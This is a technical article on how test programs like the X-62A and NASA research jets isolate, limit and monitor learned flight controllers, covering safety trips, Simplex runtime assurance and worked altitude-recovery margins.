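# Safety sandboxes and open architectures for changing learned flight software quickly on crewed aircraft

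## Why learned flight software changes often and why aviation rules slow it down

A learned controller is flight software whose behavior comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. It is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. A training program adjusts the constants in that chain, called weights, until the output is good. Learned controllers have flown small drones for years, and since December 2022 they have also flown a crewed jet, the X-62A. It is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses as a flying laboratory.

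Engineers change learned flight controllers constantly. The X-62A team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That count misses some changes, because retraining a network can alter how the aircraft flies without altering any code. Aviation's software rules were developed for programs that people write, check in detail and then seldom change, and under those rules every change means more checking.

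### Inner loop and outer loop

On an F-16, the stick sends an electrical signal to the flight control computer instead of moving the tail through cables or rods. Many times a second, the computer reads sensors for rotation, acceleration and airspeed, calculates how far each control surface should move, and commands the actuators. The F-16's designers made the airframe slightly unstable in pitch to gain agility, so a pilot without the computer could not hold the nose steady.

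Engineers divide flight control into two loops. The inner loop moves the control surfaces to reach and hold a commanded pitch or roll rate, and it corrects for a gust within a fraction of a second. The outer loop, ordinarily a human pilot or an autopilot, chooses the maneuver, such as turning toward another aircraft, climbing, or pulling harder.

A network can run in either control loop. In the miniature aircraft of *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025), the network sends commands to a fast conventional controller of angular velocity, so ordinary code still runs the inner loop. Between 2006 and 2008, NASA tested a more intrusive arrangement on a crewed aircraft, in which a network adjusted the flight controls themselves. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that, with control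 surface faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch rate to occasional pilot-induced oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of step and amplify each other. Verifying such controls was a main aim of NASA's next project, which began in 2009.

### How a network learns to fly

The usual method for teaching a network to maneuver is reinforcement learning. The software tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, compare the terms with those of control theory. The control law becomes a "policy", and the cost function to minimize becomes a reward function to maximize. The engineer specifies the reward function rather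 than the policy, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over a whole flight.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry in a contest between programs flying simulated F-16s, run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. The entry beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five to nil. Its networks took the pilot's place, sending aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle inputs to the F-16's flight control system 50 times per simulated second. They left the aircraft's inner control loop in place.

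The contest rewarded only damage to the opponent, which an untrained network almost never achieves, so the team added rewards and penalties of its own. One concerned the altitude floor of 1,000 feet, below which an aircraft lost the match. At height *h* in feet the penalty was

−4 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−(*h* − 1300)/20))]

which comes to almost nothing at 1,400 feet, to 2 points at 1,300 and to practically the full 4 at 1,000. Nothing in the finished network forbids descent through the floor. Low flight was expensive in training, so training pushed the weights away from it, on the whole. When a particular opponent forced many breaches of the floor, the team read this as a sign that the agent needed a component with better low-altitude tactics.

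Much of the constant change comes from revising the reward functions. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched playbacks of the simulated fights, and the team reshaped the rewards until the behavior looked right. Each new reward required new training, which took up to a month for the networks that flew the aircraft and up to a week for the network that chose among them. Training that long doesn't fit between two flights on the same day, so any change engineers make within hours must be smaller or prepared in advance.

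### Why flight differs from simulation

The simulator in the trials supplied every position and speed without sensor noise. Even so, Pope and colleagues found that identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million when they ran on different graphics processors. The difference compounded fifty times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two.

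Real flight adds noisy sensors, irregular delays and actuators that follow commands imprecisely. It also exposes problems with learned behavior that a simulator does not penalize. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of jerky commands, which may be the best choice under an idealized model of flight but strain a real drone's rotors and reduce its control authority. To make the simulator less idealized, the training runs varied the drone's mass and moments of inertia by 10 percent either way and added random errors to its movement, but this prepares a network only for the errors its designers anticipated.

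In the drone experiments of *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), a measure of tracking error that gives more weight to later errors was 35 to 60 percent higher in flight than in simulation for every algorithm. All the algorithms still settled on the commanded value, but their response before settling was worse, and that response matters most in hard maneuvering.

The cause of a bad flight can be hard to find, too. The fixed-wing interceptor in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) had trouble keeping a real target in view, and either the controller or the vision system could have been the cause. A test with a virtual target ruled out the controller. In earlier flights, the policy had also received telemetry at only 10 to 20 updates a second, after training on 40 to 50.

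These figures come from small drones and are not a reliable guide to how a fighter would behave. Less has been published about the X-62A. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the program manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", and gave no measurements. He concluded that developers need test aircraft on which they can learn and try again quickly.

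### How aviation assures software that people wrote

Civil regulators want aircraft electronics to fail catastrophically only about once in a billion flight hours, a target that Hobbs and Li cite. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no flight-test program can show that a system meets the target. The evidence has to come largely from how engineers designed and checked the system. This approach, called design-time assurance, uses review, analysis and testing before flight to show that software does what it should.

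The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which an industry committee completed in 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, accepts it as one way to comply with its regulations. Developers first ask what would happen if the software failed. The answer determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives they must meet.

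| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety, possible serious or fatal injuries | 69 |
| C | Major: significantly smaller safety margin or heavier crew workload | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller margin or heavier workload | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The X-62A is a military aircraft, and the armed forces have their own airworthiness criteria, but DO-178C is still the clearest statement of what conventional assurance requires.

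It centers on tracing each requirement to code and tests. If the altitude floor from the dogfight applied to an ordinary autopilot, a system requirement would forbid descent below 1,000 feet. A software requirement would specify which altitude reading to compare with the floor and what to command. A few lines of code would implement that requirement, and test cases just above and just below 1,000 feet would exercise those lines. A reviewer could trace the links in either direction. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that at Level A, code that traces to no requirement counts as a defect in the certification evidence even if it works perfectly.

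Now suppose that someone raises the floor to 1,500 feet. When a developer modifies approved software, the FAA expects a change impact analysis, which identifies what the modification affects and which verification the developer must repeat. Here it affects one number, the lines of code that read it and the tests attached to those lines. The guidance sets no timetable. The time goes into the analysis, the repeated tests and the paperwork that records them. Tracing limits this work because it lets the developer show what the change did not affect.

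### Why a network fits that scheme badly

To raise a learned controller's minimum altitude, engineers would change the training penalty for flying below it and retrain. Retraining may change any of the network's weights, even if the code that runs the network stays the same. It may also unintentionally change how the aircraft flies at 20,000 feet, so an impact analysis has no obvious place to stop.

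*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines which objectives of DO-178C a neural network could meet. Tracing fails because nobody can say which weights implement which function. Test coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run, in order to expose code that no requirement explains. A network's code has hardly any branches, so a single random input can run all of it, which makes full coverage uninformative. Treating the weights as a data file that the program loads does not help, because the developer would then have to verify all behavior that results from the file.

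They still concluded that a developer could certify a low-criticality network under the existing standard, provided it does not continue learning in flight, because the objectives that a network cannot meet do not apply at Level D. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extended the analysis to Level C for a network that reads airport signs. Tracing was still a problem, and the paper did not address structural coverage. A network whose failure could crash the aircraft would belong at Level A, unless something else would prevent the crash.

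More testing does not close the gap. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests can establish correct behavior over a very large range of inputs. Reluplex, a well-known method of mathematical proof, requires computation that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Zietsman attributes the problem to non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. For flight control, this seems to me only a small part of the difficulty. A network with frozen weights and no random sampling gives almost exactly the same output for the same input on the same hardware, but a reviewer still cannot say which requirement any of its outputs serves.

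Engineers find a learned controller's faults by flying it and correct them by retraining, but in principle each retraining means that the evidence that justified the last flight has to be reviewed again. European regulators have begun to write rules for learned software, but AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes the first proposal as still pending. Test teams have worked around this problem by relying on parts of the aircraft that do not change with the network to keep the flight safe.

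### Isolation, monitoring and modular software

Isolation keeps the learned controller off the computer that runs the aircraft's own flight controls. The original software is unchanged, so the evidence for it remains valid, and it takes over again when the experiment ends or goes wrong. Kohler cites the lack of such independent control as one reason machine learning had historically been prohibited in flight-critical systems. The X-62A has this separation, and DARPA (2026) describes a kit that automates the controls of standard F-16s without changing their core software and lets the pilot move between human and AI control with a switch. Isolation protects the software but not the flight path, because an isolated network that has the controls can still command a dive.

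Runtime assurance addresses the dive by adding a monitor, which is trusted software or hardware simple enough to verify by conventional means. The monitor tracks the aircraft while the network flies and overrides the network when necessary. Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. Their example is the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which monitors a human pilot rather than a network. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. They credit it with saving 13 pilots. The system works regardless of why the pilot is heading for the ground, and a monitor can likewise work without an explanation of how a network reaches its decisions. Developers must instead prove that the monitor and the recovery maneuver work every time.

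Modular software limits how far a change can spread. In an open architecture, which has published interfaces, engineers can replace one part without changing the others, even if the new part comes from another company. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School put a third party's agent on the X-62A's open mission computer, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Pope and colleagues had done something similar inside a single agent. They separately trained the networks that flew the aircraft, froze their weights, and then trained another network to choose among them. An interface defines what passes between two parts, but it does not guarantee that the old parts will handle whatever a new one sends.

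### What "safety sandbox" means

In Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using*, Chris Cotting, the Test Pilot School's director of research, described constraints on the X-62A "that kind of keep us in a safety sandbox". If the aircraft violates one, the experimental system disengages automatically and the jet reverts to its normal F-16 flight controls. A safety sandbox in this sense is a set of flight limits and a mechanism that takes control away from the experimental software when the aircraft reaches one.

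The word "sandbox" has two other common uses. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which an authority lets companies try a new product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed for a time. On an ordinary computer, a sandbox restricts the files, memory and network connections a program can reach. This could keep a learned controller from corrupting another program on the same machine, but the controller could still fly the aircraft into a hillside using commands that the sandbox permits.

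## Separating the learned controller from the aircraft's own flight controls

Engineers isolate an experimental controller by running it on its own processor and adding a mechanism that determines whether that processor or the original flight control computer moves the control surfaces. If the experimental software freezes or sends nonsensical commands, the mechanism switches back to the original computer.

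Test organizations developed this arrangement long before anyone wanted to put a neural network in a fighter. They wanted to try new control laws, the formulas that turn stick movements and sensor readings into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. *Initial Flight Test of the Production Support Flight Control Computers* (Carter and Stephenson, 1999) explains that a fault in a control law can destroy the aircraft, so each version needs extremely thorough testing unless the aircraft can return to a control system that already works.

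### One command through the X-62A

The X-62A first flew in 1992 as an in-flight simulator, an F-16 that could imitate the handling of other aircraft. Its simulation equipment is now called the VISTA Simulation System (VSS). In 1996 the aircraft simulated the F-22. Before those flights, Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that one of two VSS computers would run the F-22's control laws and drive the F-16's digital flight control system. In 2022 the Air Force replaced the VSS with a modern version and added the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), a Lockheed Martin computer architecture that hosts learned controllers from different developers.

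In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public account of the command path. In September 2024 they flew the X-62A with a safety module that adjusted a human pilot's commands and passed them on through SACS. A learned controller loaded into SACS presumably sends its commands by much the same route.

Suppose that the aircraft is flying level at 250 meters per second, about 490 knots, and the network's output calls for a 4 g pull-up. SACS has supplied the network with the aircraft's state, and the network has returned a load factor and a roll rate. Load factor is lift divided by weight, which the crew feel as a multiple of normal gravity. SACS converts the load factor into a pitch rate, the speed at which the nose should rise, and the roll rate needs no conversion. The simplified equations of motion that Singletary and colleagues use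 show the size of the result. With the wings level,

pitch rate = (*g* / *V*) × (*N* − cos *θ*)

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, *V* the true airspeed, *N* the load factor and *θ* the pitch angle. In steady level flight *N* is 1 and the pitch rate is zero. At 4 g and 250 meters per second it is about 0.12 radians, or 6.7 degrees, per second.

The model-following algorithm, also added in 2022, uses a mathematical model of the aircraft that the X-62A is imitating. In outline, the model predicts how that aircraft would respond to a command, and the algorithm finds the movements of the control surfaces that make the X-62A respond the same way. The crew engages a simulated F-16 even when the aircraft under study is an F-16. Cotting told Breaking Defense that this removes the peculiarities of one particular airframe. It should also make the X-62A behave more like the aircraft on which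 the network trained.

When the VSS is engaged, it sends its surface commands to the F-16's flight control computer, which relays them to the actuators instead of applying the F-16's own control laws to the pilot's stick inputs. A block diagram in *VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001), a briefing for researchers who might use the aircraft, shows five actuator commands on this path and a separate command for the throttle. Sensors measure the aircraft's resulting motion and send the data to both the VSS and the flight control computer.

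The flight control computer can fly the aircraft without the VSS, but the VSS cannot move a control surface without the flight control computer. Cotting's description of the VSS and SACS as "completely independent" of the flight control system is therefore true in only one direction. Calspan (2022), which developed the updated VSS software, likewise describes the system as working alongside the original computer without replacing it.

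The network in this example does outer-loop work, and conventional code in the VSS computes the surface positions. In the 2001 diagram, the F-16's own control laws, along with any protections built into them, are out of the loop while the VSS is engaged. The aircraft therefore needs another way to stay within its limits.

### What happens in a safety trip

If a badly retrained network keeps commanding more load factor, the X-62A can disengage it automatically, which test crews call a safety trip. More than 200 monitored limits can cause a trip, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of what the system may monitor: load factor, airspeed, roll rate, angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), sideslip, and the position and speed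 of each control surface.

When the load factor gets too close to its limit, the trip cuts off the VSS's commands. The flight control computer returns to the F-16's control laws and takes its inputs from the rear cockpit, where the safety pilot has a full set of controls. The safety pilot can also disengage the system by hand at any time. The network may keep producing commands, but they no longer reach the control surfaces.

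The aircraft is still pitching up when this happens, and the original control laws have to stop the motion. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot in the dogfight tests. He told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". The limits therefore have to be well below what the airframe can withstand. Hobbs and colleagues describe the VSS's operating envelope as a smaller region within the F-16's full flight envelope, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

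The trips had already been shown to work in the late 1990s, before the aircraft moved to the Test Pilot School. When the Air Force rebuilt the VSS for machine learning, it changed the computers and the operating system but left the trips unchanged. The rebuilt aircraft first flew on September 20, 2022, and early flights that autumn checked that the F-16's flight controls still worked with the new equipment attached.

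Gray linked the unchanged safety trips to the school's rating of every machine-learning flight test as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. His argument is sound for the hazards the trips cover. A load factor monitor reacts to the aircraft's motion regardless of what produced the command, so two decades of experience with simulated aircraft also applies to networks. But a network may approach the limits faster, or approach several at once, in ways that hand-written control laws seldom did.

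The trips also don't measure every hazard. The examples Hobbs and colleagues give include neither altitude nor distance from other aircraft. In the test they analyze, a separate monitor handles collision avoidance and airspace boundaries, with the safety pilot as backup. A low-risk rating for a whole flight must also depend on those protections.

### Why a change could take less than an hour

Thurling and Landers classed the VSS computers as not critical to safety of flight, so engineers could reprogram them with little administrative work and have the aircraft ready to fly in less than an hour. The classification depends on the worst effect of a failure, as it does under DO-178C. If the VSS fails, the F-16's own computer takes over and the test point ends.

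That classification holds only as long as the takeover works. It shifts the burden of proof from the experimental software to the flight control computer, the limits and the disengage mechanism, and changing any of those three should be expected to take more than an hour. The one-hour figure also excludes most of a developer's work. Thurling and Landers said the customer's own software development was what limited the pace, and two review boards, one technical and one for safety, examined each test plan.

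The school accepted a smaller flight envelope in return. With the VSS engaged, the X-62A could fly between −2.44 and +6.8 g, while an ordinary F-16 can pull 9 g. This limit hardly matters for a study of handling qualities, but it prevents a network learning to dogfight from practicing the hardest turns that a human opponent in an ordinary F-16 could make.

Long before the current networks, the arrangement accommodated software that changed itself. In 1996 the aircraft flew with a "self-designing controller", which estimated the aircraft's characteristics in flight and adjusted its control law to match. In one demonstration the VSS simulated the loss of half the horizontal tail, and the aircraft still handled well enough to land. More recently, an official in an Air Force Research Laboratory program said the design of the trips let the program's team update an agent and fly it again within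 hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

### The VENOM kit on standard F-16s

The X-62A is a single aircraft with special equipment accumulated over three decades, and its latest upgrade cost about $15 million. The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) program, run by the Air Force and DARPA, adds the switchable kit described earlier, called an Autonomy Kit, to ordinary F-16s without changing their core software.

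DARPA describes the kit's interface with the flight controls as novel but doesn't specify where the commands enter. If they enter where the pilot's stick signals normally do, the F-16's own control laws still process all of them and apply their built-in limits. That would be stronger protection than the X-62A has, because the VSS calculates surface positions itself.

The program's stated test goals are consistent with such a design but do not prove that the program uses it. King reports in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that engineers planned to confirm in an F-16 simulator that no command from the autonomy software could damage the aircraft, injure the pilot, or exceed the flight envelope. The modification includes an auto-throttle, so the software can command thrust as well as the control surfaces.

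The modified aircraft began flying in June 2026, and an agent first controlled one in July. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* describes the months of ground testing that preceded these flights. The program gains several test aircraft with the sensors and mission systems of the operational fleet, but it gives up the X-62A's ability to imitate other aircraft. It also relies on a new interface, whereas the X-62A's safety trips have been in use since the 1990s.

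### NASA's research flight control computers

NASA placed its experimental software closer to the production flight controls. For an F/A-18 that flew in 1998, engineers put a research processor in the same box as the production processors. The production system handled all of the research processor's input and output through shared memory. The pilot armed the research system from a cockpit display and then engaged it with a button on the stick. Control returned to the production control laws when the pilot used a switch on the stick, or automatically if the aircraft violated a limit or the system detected a failure.

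For the first four flights, the team loaded a copy of the standard F/A-18 control laws, so any difference the pilots felt would come from the added processor and its connections. The pilots reported no difference.

A later F/A-18, tail number 853, also had external research computers for adaptive control, in which the control law adjusts itself during flight. *Capability Description for NASA's F/A-18 TN 853 as a Testbed* (Hanson, 2009) lists several degrees of authority an experiment could have, from adding increments to the pilot's stick and pedal inputs, to combining its surface commands with those of a standard control law, to replacing that law completely. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* covers NASA's use of an F/A-18 to test the adaptive part of the autopilot for its Space Launch System rocket.

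On number 853, NASA held the code that checked the disengage limits to its highest software standard. Experiments normally met a lower standard, with a simpler development process and less testing, so engineers could change them between flights. The disengage limits were fixed, but an experimenter could set additional limits if they were tighter.

Between 2006 and 2008, a neural network adjusted the flight controls of the NF-15B, a modified F-15. The network ran on a single-channel research computer connected to a flight control system with four redundant channels. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that using a single channel simplified the hardware and software. But one fault could then cause the computer to send a wrong command, so the team put the safety monitors in the original flight control computers.

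### What the design choices buy and cost

A separate computer lets engineers change the experiment without touching the code needed to fly the aircraft home. It also confines a software crash or memory fault to the experimental side. However, it adds equipment and delay. On aircraft number 853, using the external computers added 12.5 milliseconds to commands for the tail, ailerons and flaps, and 25 milliseconds to those for the rudders. This matters little for a network that chooses maneuvers, but in the inner loop, delay reduces stability and makes pilot-induced oscillations more likely.

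The more authority an experiment has, meaning how far and how fast it may move the control surfaces, the smaller its flight envelope has to be. The F/A-18 teams granted full authority and accepted a small envelope. Carter and Stephenson describe designing for a fault in which the software drives every surface to the worst possible position as fast as the actuators can move. The team flew only where the aircraft would survive such a fault, with a ceiling of 32,500 feet and a speed limit of 250 knots. It set the automatic disengagement at 4 g to protect a structural limit of 6 g.

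The NF-15B flew faster, at up to Mach 0.95, and a disengage limit alone was not enough for it. The engineers examined a "hardover", a command that drives a control surface rapidly to an extreme and holds it there. When they inserted one in pitch, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. A hardover in roll did not trigger the monitor because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit. The pilot had asked that no disengagement disturb trimmed flight by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

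Larson and colleagues solved this by restricting authority with a "floating limiter", which allows rapid commands but stops them from continuing for long in one direction. The peak in the pitch case fell to about 2.3 g. In another simulated case, a hardover loaded the forward fuselage to more than twice its design limit without the limiter, but to well below 80 percent of that limit with it.

The pilot had to pull the stick back no faster than the limiter allowed. In a few of the most severe simulated failures, the limiter disengaged the network almost immediately, even though the network was meant to compensate for failures.

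A small envelope makes recovery easier but excludes the conditions in which a combat aircraft is most useful. Each safety trip also ends the maneuver and its data collection. Singletary and colleagues argue that trips can be too restrictive for hard maneuvering. Their module instead gradually blends in a safe command as the aircraft nears a limit. One purpose of their load factor test was to avoid safety trips.

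### Failures that isolation leaves

If the network, the monitor and the original control laws all rely on the same false airspeed reading, the network may fly badly without the monitor disengaging it, and reverting to the original laws will not correct the reading. NASA's F/A-18 research processor had this weakness because it received all its data through the production computers. In the 2001 layout, the VSS had its own paired accelerometers and rate gyros, while the F-16 had four sets of gyros. Comparing four readings can identify a faulty instrument, but comparing two can show only that they disagree.

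Hobbs and colleagues list loss of sensing and loss of GPS among conditions that can lead to several hazards at once. The NF-15B team was unsure of the quality of the sideslip signal, so it built in a choice of four sources, including a filtered signal and a calculated estimate.

A sensor that only the experiment uses is less of a threat to reversion. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62A used infrared data to guide itself into position against a T-38 jet. A false infrared reading could send the aircraft toward the wrong point, but the F-16's control laws do not need that reading to take over.

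The learned controller and the original control laws use the same actuators, so reverting to the original laws cannot free a jammed one. Surfaces also take time to move. If the learned controller has moved the tail to full deflection, the original laws must bring it back while the aircraft continues to rotate. Monitoring the surfaces, as the VSS does, can give earlier warning than waiting for the aircraft to respond.

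The original software may be working correctly but take over when the aircraft is already too slow, too steeply nose-down or too close to the ground to recover. Choosing an airframe that recovers easily reduces this risk. Hanson cites the F/A-18's robust ability to recover from unusual attitudes and from departures, in which the aircraft leaves controlled flight. The pilot's condition also affects recovery. Hobbs and colleagues consider a pilot who is disoriented or has lost consciousness under high g. A safety pilot who takes over after a trip has also just been through the maneuver that caused it.

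Switching from one control system to another can jolt the aircraft even when both are working properly. Many control laws contain an integrator, which adds up small errors over time so that the system can remove them. If two sets of laws run side by side, their integrators can drift apart. In ground tests of NASA's F/A-18, the two systems' tail commands diverged by about 1.5 degrees a minute while the research system was armed. Engaging the research system after more than 2 degrees of drift produced a noticeable and sometimes objectionable jolt. In flight, the drift was slightly worse, reaching about 1.8 degrees after 55 seconds.

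The same tests showed that the software left a filter uninitialized, which could disturb the directional controls for up to five seconds after engagement. Until new software could correct both faults, the team required the control room to agree before the pilot armed the system, engaged it or began to maneuver. With that rule in place, a disengagement at about 4 g caused no noticeable transient.

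The disengage mechanism can fail to act, as the NF-15B's first monitor did in the roll case, or it can act without cause. During the 1998 F/A-18 flights, the research system disengaged several times because its software indicated that a production computer channel had failed. The production system showed no such failure, and the team was still looking for the cause when Carter and Stephenson published their results. Disengaging without cause is safer than failing to disengage, but it wastes a test point and puts the crew through an unnecessary reversion.

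The available descriptions of the X-62A do not establish whether any of the trip logic runs on the VSS computers. Breaking Defense and Hobbs and colleagues both attribute the trips to the VSS, yet Thurling and Landers classed the VSS computers as not critical to safety. A monitor that ran only on those computers could fail together with the software it was monitoring. The 2001 diagram suggests a safer arrangement, because it shows the automatic monitors and the pilot's disengage control where the VSS meets the flight control computer. The equipment layout also includes a separate unit for engagement logic. The Air Force was able to replace the VSS in 2022 without changing the trips, which also suggests that the trip logic is separate. If some of it still runs on the VSS computers, a change to the VSS software needs much closer checking than a change to the network.

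## Choosing the limits and designing the runtime monitor

Wherever the trip logic runs, engineers have to make it act late enough to allow useful maneuvers but early enough that the aircraft can still be saved. The right moment depends mostly on the backup controller, which is the trusted controller or fixed maneuver that takes over.

### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime monitors for learned controllers follow a design called Simplex, in which the monitor switches control between the untrusted controller and a backup simple enough to verify. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper on upgrading control systems safely while they run. Lui Sha, who co-wrote that paper, described the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity".

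The backup does not have to do the untrusted controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For example, when a network is maneuvering the aircraft behind an opponent, its backup only has to level the wings and climb. Running several copies of the same network would protect against a failed processor, but every copy would have the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as the reason for pairing controllers of different designs.

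The standards body ASTM International turned the idea into an aviation standard in 2017 and revised it in 2021 as F3269-21. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses these names for the parts:

| Name in F3269-21 | What it does |
|---|---|
| Complex function | Flies the aircraft without full assurance; here, the learned controller |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the trusted parts use it |
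| Safety monitor | Decides whether the complex function may keep control |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe after a takeover; here, the backup controller |
| RTA switch | Connects the selected controller ("RTA" is run-time assurance) |

Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft the revision, explain two of its requirements. First, the trusted parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed on its own. If a network's failure could destroy the aircraft, its monitor, switch and backup must all meet Level A. Second, wherever the complex function operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehavior and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing for some combination of speed and altitude, the developer must supply it or forbid flight there.

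ASTM wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft but states that it may suit some aspects of approving crewed ones. The standard also allows a human to act as the recovery function.

### Why the limit itself is too late

The monitor has to take control while the backup controller can still recover, which may be before the aircraft reaches any limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time. The paper distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which a given controller can keep respecting the limits indefinitely. The monitor therefore has to intervene before the aircraft leaves the backup controller's safe set.

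Before allowing the untrusted controller's next move, the monitor should check whether the backup could still recover after it. Many designs instead predict what the untrusted controller will do over the next few seconds and intervene if the prediction breaks a limit. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show with a three-state example that this can fail. In the starting state, the backup could keep the system safe forever. The untrusted controller's next move breaks no limit, so the monitor allows it, but from the new state both controllers lead straight to the forbidden one. Predicting further ahead does not solve the problem, because the path to the forbidden state can also be longer.

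A team can change the network more quickly if the monitor predicts only the backup's behavior. That monitor can stay the same after each retraining, whereas one that predicts the network's behavior needs new evidence.

### A worked example: diving toward an altitude floor

Suppose an aircraft flying at constant speed *V* is diving at an angle *γ* below the horizontal. The monitor commands a recovery, the pull-up begins *t* seconds later, and the aircraft holds a load factor *n* until it is level.

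During the delay it loses *V*·*t*·sin *γ* of height. During the pull-up, the equation given earlier for the X-62A sets the pitch rate at (*g*/*V*)(*n* − cos *θ*), where *θ* is the pitch angle, while height changes at *V*·sin *θ*. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the height change per unit of pitch. Summing that from the dive angle to level flight gives the second term of the formula:

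height lost = *V*·*t*·sin *γ* + (*V*²/*g*)·ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)]

Here *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared, and ln is the natural logarithm. An aircraft flying at 200 meters per second (about 390 knots) that starts a 5 g pull after a one-second delay loses about 234 meters of altitude from a 30-degree dive and 430 meters from a 45-degree dive.

If the altitude floor is 1,000 feet (305 meters) above flat ground and the monitor waits until the aircraft crosses it to start the recovery, the 30-degree dive ends about 230 feet (70 meters) above the ground and the 45-degree dive ends in a crash. To keep the steeper dive above the floor, the monitor must start the recovery at about 2,400 feet (730 meters).

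| Delay | Pull | Height lost from 30° | Height lost from 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 g | 234 m | 430 m |
| 2 s | 5 g | 334 m | 571 m |
| 1 s | 3 g | 364 m | 699 m |
| 2 s | 3 g | 464 m | 840 m |

Each extra second of delay adds 100 meters to the height lost in the shallower dive and 141 meters in the steeper one. Pulling 3 g instead of 5 almost doubles the height lost during the pull, but an engineer might still have to plan on 3 g because a slow aircraft may be unable to pull harder. The height lost during the pull also grows with the square of the speed. At 250 meters per second, the 45-degree recovery with a one-second delay and a 5 g pull takes 627 meters.

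Besides computing time, the delay has to include the time the aircraft may need to roll its wings level first and the time its load factor then takes to build. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) uses an aircraft model in which the load factor completes about 63 percent of a commanded change in the first second. In this example, the aircraft would lose nearly as much height from that lag alone as from a full second of delay. The model also limits the commanded roll rate to 90 degrees per second, so an inverted aircraft would need at least two seconds to roll upright.

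### Margin for sensor and model error

The formula treats every input as exact. Suppose the instruments show a 45-degree dive at 200 meters per second, but the true values are 47 degrees and 205 meters per second, and the wings produce 4.5 g instead of 5. The height lost rises from 430 to 522 meters. If the altimeter also reads 20 meters too high, the monitor has to act at an indicated 542 meters above the floor, so four fairly small errors have added about 110 meters.

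*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal method for calculating such a margin. The method estimates uncertain properties of the vehicle during operation, bounds how far the real recovery could stray from the predicted one, and tightens the limits by that amount. An error early in the prediction can grow exponentially, so shorter recovery maneuvers need less margin. The method requires known ranges for the uncertain properties, and damage could put an aircraft outside them. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions.

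### Safe sets for other limits

Few recoveries have a formula that someone can solve on paper. For the rest, the monitor simulates the backup maneuver during flight.

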